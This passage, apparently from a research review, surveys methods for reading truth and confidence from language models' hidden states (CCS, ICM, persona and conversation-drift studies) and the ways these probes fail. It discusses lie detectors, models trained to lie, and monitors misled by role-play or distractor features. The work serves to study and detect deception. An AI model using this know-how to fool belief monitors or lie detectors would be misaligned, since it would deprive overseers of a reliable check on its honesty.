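This result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Putting correctly answered questions before the prompt had a similar effect on the model, so it may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of the model the probe read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The probe that stayed accurate read the encoder, while the accuracy of a probe on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. So a confusing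 prompt can disrupt the later stages of the computation and leave usable information in the earlier ones. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the loss. Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that finds the direction along which data vary most. It reached 70.1% when applied to the differences between the two hidden states in each pair, without using the consistency rule. In Fry and colleagues' tests on five datasets, probes with random weights averaged 64%, CCS 71% and probes trained with labels 87%. The contrast pairs, the normalisation and the choice of sign seem to produce much of the accuracy before any training.

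### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features in a model would satisfy the same consistency rule as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Suppose that someone adds the word "banana" or "shed" at random to each of four questions:

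| Question | Right answer | Added word | Truth probe (p+, p−) | Word probe (p+, p−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | Yes | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is iron a gas? | No | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The truth probe is correct on all four questions. The word probe outputs Yes whenever the word is "banana" and is correct on half of the questions. Both have a loss of exactly zero, so the loss provides no basis for choosing between them.

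To prove this in general, let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p+ = h and p− = 1 − h. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms are zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result. With a small correction to the loss, any probe's answers can be reversed on any set of questions without changing the loss, by replacing p+ and p− with 1 − p+ and 1 − p− on those questions. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). Under the original loss, this change lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term unintentionally rewards low numbers. They corrected the term by using the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02.

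These theorems describe which solutions the loss allows, but not which one training will find. A linear probe can only use properties that the hidden states separate along a direction, and it will tend to find the most prominent of these. That property could still be truth, so experiments are needed to determine whether it is.

### Planted words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran the banana test with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The two versions of each review in a contrast pair ended in "positive" and "negative", followed by the planted word "Banana" or "Shed". They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting weights. The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the planted words, but their accuracy fell to chance when the words were added. Many of the CCS probes then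 identified the planted word 100% of the time, and PCA also mostly found it.

A linear probe can detect the planted word even though the word is the same in both versions of a pair and might be expected to cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens because models represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 for "positive" with "banana" and for "negative" with "shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. In a banana review, this number is +1 in the positive version and −1 in the negative one, and in a shed review the signs are reversed. The number averages to zero over all the positive versions, so normalisation does not remove it. A probe that reads it will be consistent and confident, but its output will indicate the planted word.

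Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distraction. They gave the model a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice before asking for the model's own. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. The prompt made this result fairly easy to produce, because it described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

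In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and giving wrong answers for companies on purpose, because she dislikes capitalism, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA was less affected.

Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained information about the right answers, but the label-free methods had picked out something else. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same problem, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human text, and each person's beliefs can be consistent. Burns had responded to this kind of worry by suggesting that there might be only a few such features, which researchers could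 list and check. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many.

Their experiments don't quite show that the probes found Alice's beliefs, as they acknowledge. A probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one Alice used, which is a combination of the kind Laurito and colleagues describe. If so, the finding is less about simulated minds, but it is no less of a problem for CCS.

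### Cluster normalisation and other objectives

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They average the two hidden states in each pair, which keeps a planted word, because both versions contain it, but cancels truth, because one version is true and the other false. They then use a clustering algorithm to sort the averages into groups, such as banana reviews and shed reviews, and normalise each group separately. Within the banana group, every positive version has +1 in the troublesome position, so subtracting their average removes it. The difference between true and false remains, because about half of the positive versions in each group are true.

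Results for Mistral-7B were mixed:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice distracted their probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies in any of three models. So the severity of the problem varies between models. Cluster normalisation didn't help when the wording of the prompt changed. On a set of deliberately tricky claims, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor, and cluster normalisation changed each figure by at most one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues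 say that their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

Fry and colleagues changed the objective to look for a direction along which the two hidden states in a contrast pair lie far apart while their midpoint stays near zero. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% with the best balance between those two aims, but they needed labels to find that balance. They concluded that the contrast pairs matter more than the exact objective.

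*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why the CCS loss works. On five datasets where CCS reached 87% to 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100%, but the consistency term alone reached only 60% to 70%. Adding other ways of blocking the trivial solution, in which every output is 0.5, didn't help the consistency term. A direction along which the hidden states barely vary looks consistent only because every output is close to 0.5. The confidence term favours directions with high variance, and these often include truth when the contrast pairs are well made. This preference also explains why the probe can pick up a prominent distracting feature instead of truth.

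Their alternative measures consistency relative to variance. In one version, they look for the direction v, of length one, that makes this sum as negative as possible:

sum over pairs of (v·x+)(v·x−)

Here x+ and x− are the two normalised hidden states. The product is negative when they fall on opposite sides of zero, and large in magnitude when both are far from zero. Standard linear algebra solves this exactly, without random starting weights, and ranks all the other directions too. Accuracy was about the same as for CCS, but the ranking is useful because if several directions score highly, the pairs probably differ in more than truth.

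On COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, CCS did little better than chance on average. The top-ranked direction tracked whether an event was pleasant, while the second separated right from wrong answers with 70% accuracy. Researchers can therefore use the ranking to notice that something is wrong, but they still had to read the examples and check the labels to find out which direction tracked truth.

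### Searching through the model's output instead

CCS and the methods derived from it read hidden states. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) also does this, keeping the CCS probe and adding measures of how robust its readings are. The best-known successor, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), instead uses only the probabilities that a model gives to answer tokens. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a complete set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

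Suppose a prompt shows a model twenty solutions to maths problems, with "True" after the correct ones and "False" after the others. The model can pick up the pattern and predict the next label confidently. With random labels there is no pattern to pick up. ICM scores a set of labels as

score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one problem that are both labelled "True". Without this penalty, the search could give every example the same label, which is very easy to predict. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It always keeps a change that raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

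Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. They compared the result with a CCS probe and with fine-tuning on reference labels:

| Task | CCS probe | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless reply) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

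The reference labels for Alpaca came from single human annotators, which is why ICM could beat them. The comparison with CCS is somewhat uneven, because fine-tuning changes the whole model while CCS fits one linear probe to a fixed model. Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. People were right about 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, which was as good as training on correct labels.

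"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also includes a task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentioned the sun was labelled "better". ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. ICM can only bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, much as CCS can only find one that is prominent in the hidden states.

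*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the gain is possible without ICM. On Alpaca, prompting the model with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of prompting it with correct labels. On both Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's own first answers, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on a small set of correct labels. When many more correct labels were available, ordinary fine-tuning improved by about ten points, while the simple label-free methods mostly did not improve.

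The TruthfulQA result may also be partly due to leaked information. The rule against contradictions revealed which answers to a question shared the same correct label. If one answer was obviously false, the others in its group had to be false too, even when the model couldn't have judged them alone. One of Wen's coauthors had reproduced the main findings with separate code, but Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble using the published code. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

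*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM and similar methods work by favouring answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, which guards against overfitting. Like ICM, this theoretical account concerns the model's behaviour and not its hidden states. If the account is right, these methods may also favour widespread misconceptions, because the model learned from text that people wrote. Avoiding labels removes one source of human error but leaves the errors in the training text. Shrivastava and colleagues warn of failure when human beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong.

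### Harder tests

Most of these evaluations used data with equal numbers of true and false examples, no strong distractions and a definite answer to every question. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these conveniences one at a time. They tested CCS and PCA, which use hidden states, and prompting methods, which use the output margin. One of the prompting methods gives the model its own answers as examples, and is similar to ICM but needs less compute.

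The strong distraction was a professor's opinion added to maths problems, which agreed at random with the right or the wrong solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points. With extra punctuation most lost less than five, and with a change of tense less than two, which fits the idea that more prominent features cause larger losses. Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA in the professor test. On statements by politicians, nearly every method tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was accurate, even though the question in the prompt was about accuracy. The prompting methods failed here as well as the probes, so using output probabilities instead of hidden states doesn't avoid the problem.

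Unbalanced training data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected from the arithmetic of normalisation. But the researchers were surprised that both methods did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle. Instead, the scores for opinions spread about as widely as those for maths. In one example, CCS had mainly separated the maths from the politics.

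Researchers saw these failures only because they had the right answers to compare with. A label-free method would give confident, consistent answers to questions that nobody can check, whether or not it had failed.

### Using labels for part of the work

One compromise is to train a probe on easy questions, which people can label, and hope that it also works on harder ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on number comparisons and used it to tell safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method passed 0.75 when almost all the training sequences were safe. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it reached only 0.67, and it failed on the politicians' statements, as did the other methods. Combining it with the CCS loss helped only sometimes.

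Labels from one setting can also be nearly useless in another. *Circe* (2026) tested two label-trained classifiers on answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which differed from the classifiers' training data. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 on four benchmarks. Three label-free methods were more consistent, exceeding 0.55 on every benchmark, though that threshold is only slightly above chance (0.5).

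Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use labels to fit a probe under one instruction and unlabelled comparisons to keep it working under others. The model sees the same question and proposed answer under several instructions, such as to reply "Yes" or "No", or to reply "A" or "B". Since the answer's correctness doesn't change, any consistent difference between the hidden states must come from the instruction. These differences lie mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which the researchers remove from the probe.

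When the question changed from whether an answer was correct to whether it was incorrect, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650, while the adjusted probe reached 0.802. After the same kind of change in a task that asked whether a reply was safe, the ordinary probe scored 0.480 and the adjusted probe 0.891. Removing random directions didn't help. A probe trained with labels under two instructions did about as well as the adjusted probe, so the main benefit of the unlabelled comparisons is that they avoid the need for a second set of labels.

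Like Laurito and colleagues, Jang and colleagues find a distraction by arranging the data so that truth cancels out, leaving the distraction. Both methods work only if researchers can vary the distraction or if it splits the data into visible groups. A misconception that the model shares with the people who wrote its training text would be the same under every instruction, so neither method would remove it.

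## Does a truth direction show what the model itself believes?

Researchers train truth probes to predict what is true, but they usually want to know what the model treats as true. The difference is hard to see on simple facts, because the models have learned them. A probe could also track what the current speaker would say, whether that speaker is the model's usual assistant persona or a character a user has asked it to play.

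### Truth, belief and role

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separate truth from role by having models play historical figures. They sort statements by whether each is true today and whether the figure would have accepted it. Their examples for Charles Darwin are:

| Statement | True today | Darwin would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Species evolve by natural selection | Yes | Yes |
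| The continents drift across the Earth | Yes | No |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light | No | Yes |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | No | No |

A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks the role's beliefs would give the same results for statements about natural selection and the Sun, but different results for statements about the continents and the aether.

These four statements can't separate what is true from what the model treats as true, because a modern model knows whether each one is true. Separating them requires questions that the model consistently gets wrong, and a way to establish the model's view without a probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) take the model's view to be its default belief, which they define as the answer its ordinary assistant persona consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled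 five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the assistant got right, so their data include no cases where default belief differs from the truth.

This definition makes lie detectors testable, but it treats what the assistant says as what the model believes. The always-YES model from the first section had no incentive to lie, so by this definition its default belief would be that every conclusion is valid.

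### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argued early on that truth probes were not yet lie detectors. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, describes their tests on LLaMA-30B. The failure on negated sentences, described earlier, persisted even when they trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test sentences and on negations from another topic. CCS did no better, reaching a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy on plain pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".

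Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection is that researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "Caesar invaded Gaul due to his ambition". Among settled sentences, the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked any of these properties instead of truth would score well. New training data can separate truth from some of them, as negated sentences did, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that researchers can't separate it from all of them and still label the sentences correctly.

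The objection shows that several explanations fit a high score, but not that they are equally likely. There is no obvious reason for a model to have a direction for "true and easy to verify online". A direction for "commonly believed" is a more serious alternative, for the same reasons that the human simulator is.

Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's degree of belief. Training penalises only the probe, not the model, for the probabilities the probe outputs. With CCS, the confidence term pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1 even if the model is unsure.

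They don't conclude that language models lack beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth may help a model predict text, in reply to the common argument that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts text. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, and people still track the truth about some things.

### Can a probe be right about every sentence?

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that a complete truth probe is impossible in principle, because any probe would give the wrong score to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe scores it as true, and true if the probe scores it as false.

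The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 only partly helps. "This sentence is not true" can have a score of 1/2, because its score x must equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" still produces a contradiction, because it should score high if its score is below 0.5 and low if it isn't.

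Jansma also built a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B from 120 labelled sentences. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only errors were on arithmetic. Its scores were erratic on paradoxical sentences about the probe itself. Self-reference alone didn't cause this, because the probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English".

The argument applies only to sentences whose truth depends on the probe's own score. "Paris is in France" is true whatever a probe outputs, and the argument allows for a probe that is right about every sentence of that kind. The argument also has little to do with directions or hidden states. A human fact-checker would face the same problem with "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false", and people don't usually distrust fact-checkers on ordinary factual claims because of it.

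### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for what a successful probe would have to find: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the probe to be mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We start by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before we consider harder ones, such as monetary policy. Linear probes do well on this requirement and are often nearly perfect on simple facts.

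**Coherence** requires the beliefs to fit together. A probe that rates "Paris is in France" as true should rate its negation as false, give a paraphrase a similar score, and correctly rate "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Linear probes only partly meet this requirement. Those trained on affirmative statements can get negations backwards, and even those trained on both affirmative and negated statements lose accuracy after heavy rewording. Coherence alone is also not enough to establish belief, since the "banana" probe satisfied the CCS loss perfectly.

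**Uniformity** requires the same readout to work across subjects. If one side of a direction marked true statements about cities but false statements about numbers, that would count as two readouts. The earlier transfer tests gave mixed evidence, since Ying and colleagues found a shared direction but probes trained on one kind of truth missed sycophantic lies. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model might track truth differently in every subject, and nobody could then read its beliefs on a new one.

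**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after a researcher shifts its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. That would be good evidence of use, and better than if the model only changed its judgment of the statement itself from TRUE to FALSE, because the model has applied the belief to a different task.

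Use is the hardest criterion to test, because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs. A model that aims to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it writes something different. A lie detector has to work when a model's answer differs from its belief, so researchers can't simply require the two to match.

### When a model doesn't use what a probe can read

Why would a hidden state contain information that the model ignores? A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The truth number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The role number is 1 if the current role calls for the answer TRUE and −1 if it calls for FALSE. The output margin between TRUE and FALSE is

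margin = 0.1 × truth number + 0.9 × role number

When the model answers as an honest assistant, the two numbers always agree. A probe on the truth number then predicts every answer, although that number supplies only a tenth of the margin. Researchers can find this out by changing the hidden state:

| Change, for a true statement | Truth number | Role number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
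| Remove the truth direction | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Remove the role direction | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Push the truth number down by 12 | −11 | 1 | −0.2 |

To remove a direction v of length one from a hidden state h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it:

new h = h − (h·v)v

This tests how much the direction ordinarily contributes. Adding a direction, which changes h to h + cv, tests whether the direction can affect the answer at all. Here c sets the size of the push. In the last row, a large enough push reverses the answer even though the model barely uses the truth number. Marks and Tegmark's interventions reversed verdicts by adding a direction, so they don't show how much the unaltered model relies on it.

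The same goes for inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along a truth direction, and Sturgeon and colleagues cite the result as evidence that these directions help to produce the output. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), a study of how context affects truth probes, Marks and Tegmark took the idea for their difference-of-means probe from this work. The result was an important early sign that truth directions could influence a model's output, but it doesn't measure how much they do so without the intervention.

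Removing a truth direction may not change the model's answer even if the model uses the information, because the model may also hold it elsewhere or may have passed it to a later token before the removal. An unchanged answer is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't use the direction at the point of removal, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the information at all.

### A scholar of the year 1500

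Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, applied the removal test to role-play. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families answered as a European scholar living in 1500. They accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth-probe readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

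Ghosh then removed the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised acceptance from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in its effect would lower acceptance to about 57%. The readings of a probe at the position of the generated answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The pattern also appeared when models answered in full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

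The example with two numbers fits these results better than two other views of what the probe reads, provided that the persona changes both numbers and the model answers mainly from the one the probe does not read. If the probe read a stable belief of the model's own, the readings should have stayed at "false" while the answers changed. If it read the judgement that produces the answer, removing the direction should have undone most of the persona's effect.

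Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect exists in at least these four model families but less certain about its mechanism. The results cover only linear probes, so a truth representation that no single direction captures could still be causing the effect.

### How far does role-play move the reading?

Sturgeon and colleagues report a much smaller shift. They tested Llama-3.3-70B with 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types from particular eras. Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time. The probe scored falsehoods the character would have believed as slightly more true than matched falsehoods the character would have rejected, but still classified them as false.

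They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in each character's voice. This raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

The models' behaviour suggests that they held these beliefs loosely. Researchers inserted a claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin stayed in character and said it was not a physicist. In related work, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that models given false facts in a prompt abandoned them under pressure, while models fine-tuned on such facts kept them.

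More intensive training had larger effects:

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training from a written description of values | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice, leading to broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

The 0.28 is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, which moved most. The other two rows concern the characters' period beliefs. Probe scores and behaviour don't rise together in this table. Within a persona, a statement's score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended it.

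Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish what a character would believe from what it would reject. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so they infer that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the persona would say. The angle supports this inference less than it seems to, because Ying and colleagues showed that two directions can be far apart in angle and still give similar scores.

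Both experiments found that readings moved in the persona's direction, so they disagree mostly about how far. They used different personas and statements, and the probes' training data may also matter. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this last possibility with eight existing probes. They collected false answers that three models wrote while playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, along with true answers from the ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed to separate the false answers from the true ones, especially when the researchers placed both under the character's prompt so that a probe couldn't use the prompt as a clue.

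To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- In the test of obedience, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer "(13)" breaks the instruction, while the false answer "[11]" follows it.
- In the test of the character's belief, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and the prompt doesn't require her to say so.
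- In the test of likelihood, a scoring rule rewards false answers and the examples follow it, so that a false answer becomes the more probable continuation.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and was also best at separating the characters' falsehoods. Some of the apparent effect of role-play on "truth" may therefore come from probes that detected obedience or likelihood instead. Better training data seems to remove part of the problem, though the new probe could still be detecting something other than truth that the three tests don't cover.

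Checking the default belief also guards against the more basic mistake of assuming that a model believes the opposite of a false statement it makes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that model organisms trained to lie often do not hold that opposite belief.

### Drift over a conversation

Users can lead a model into a role without asking it to play one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a factuality direction through several conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They fitted it to labelled contrast pairs, read the hidden state at the answer token, and computed

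margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

A positive margin means the direction generally ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a negative margin means the opposite.

A short prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two examples of reversed answers, made the margin negative. The direction might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras.

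The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. A monitor using this direction would have rated the new false answers as factual instead of flagging them.

Herrmann and Levinstein's account leaves room for the model to change its mind in such a conversation, since they think new information ought to change beliefs. But Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains the shifts better. When they scripted an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the reading shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Scripts written by another model had much the same effect as a real conversation with Gemma. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun was just as odd and contained many false claims, but it changed the reading very little.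 The model's only role there was to tell the story.

The problem was worse in larger models. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma changed little, the 12-billion one changed more, and the largest changed most. CCS, a method that needs no labels, also failed, usually doing worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation. In some conversations, adding the same direction to the hidden states had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points. An intervention that shows a model uses a direction in a short prompt may therefore not show that the model uses it the same way twenty messages later.

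Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. They also read the hidden states after the answer was in place, so they can't tell whether the changed representation caused the changed answers. Even so, their results suggest that checking a probe partway through a conversation needs to include questions about the conversation's topic. In the chakra case, the readings for general knowledge questions barely moved, so a check using only those questions would have been falsely reassuring.

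## What does a model's stated confidence measure?

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is of an answer instead of reading its hidden states. But the model may compute its stated confidence without using the information that determines whether the answer is right.

### Ways of asking

Researchers most often ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could solve a problem, before solving it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had models answer first and then rate the answer from 0 to 99. The first kind of rating should match how often the model solves the problem, so a model that succeeds on half its attempts should give 50%, whatever it then writes. The second kind is about one particular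 answer, which is either right or wrong.

A printed confidence score also leaves out the probabilities the model gave to other scores. Suppose a model gives the token "90" a probability of 0.55 and the token "30" a probability of 0.45. A program that always picks the most probable token will print 90, although the probability-weighted average is 63.

Verbal labels such as "fairly sure" are more natural to read than numbers, but someone has to assign each label a number before checking its calibration.

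Another method is to let the model pass on questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and passing scores zero. A model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c). With a three-point penalty, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Each decision shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below the cutoff, and it also depends on how willing the model is to pass.

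In the last method, we show the model a question with the answer it proposed, ask whether that answer is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "True". If the score for "True" is 2 higher than for "False", and we ignore all other tokens, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. The model doesn't have to express a number in words, but we need access to its token scores.

### The early results and what followed

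Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this last measure, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They worked mainly with models of up to 52 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities that the larger models gave to the options matched well with how often those options were correct. P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones, and worked better when the prompt included several other answers that the model had sampled.

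Their second measure was P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They sampled 30 answers from the model for each training question, then trained an extra output of the model to predict, from the question alone, how likely an answer was to be right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was in effect two-thirds. When trained on trivia, P(IK) partly carried over to other tasks such as arithmetic and programming, but it was often poorly calibrated there. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

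People usually cite these results for the claim that models know what they know, but neither measure is stated confidence. P(True) is a token probability, and P(IK) comes from an output trained on graded answers, so it is closer to a probe.

Results for stated confidence were less encouraging. As *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* recounts, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human preferences could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but were still overconfident when simply asked. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that miscalibration persisted across several ways of asking. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also reports an extreme case in which Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of a set of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated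 confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, so it was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar asked whether such a model lacks information about its own accuracy or fails to put it into words. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model attempted each problem 50 times. A linear probe predicted the share of correct attempts from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked, in a different prompt, to rate a problem without solving it.

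The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has separate signals for how likely it is to be right and how confident it will say it is.

The angle alone is weak evidence that the signals are separate, because the probes were fitted to different prompts. As with truth directions, changing the prompt can be enough to rotate a direction, and directions at wide angles can still give similar scores. Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing sets of ten directions for each signal, fitted to matched hidden states. The average angle between the sets was between 76° and 80°, about what random sets would give. But when they used differences of means under the confidence-only prompt, the two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. The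 signals therefore seem largely separate, though "orthogonal" slightly overstates the separation.

When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that hidden states that led to high confidence tended to resemble those that led to wrong answers. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort on a hard problem for engagement. That explanation is doubtful because the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

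Their interventions give better evidence that the confidence direction matters. They prompted each model to sound more or less confident about the same question, took the average difference between the resulting hidden states, and added multiples of it while the model wrote its rating:

| Model and questions | Strong push down | No push | Strong push up |
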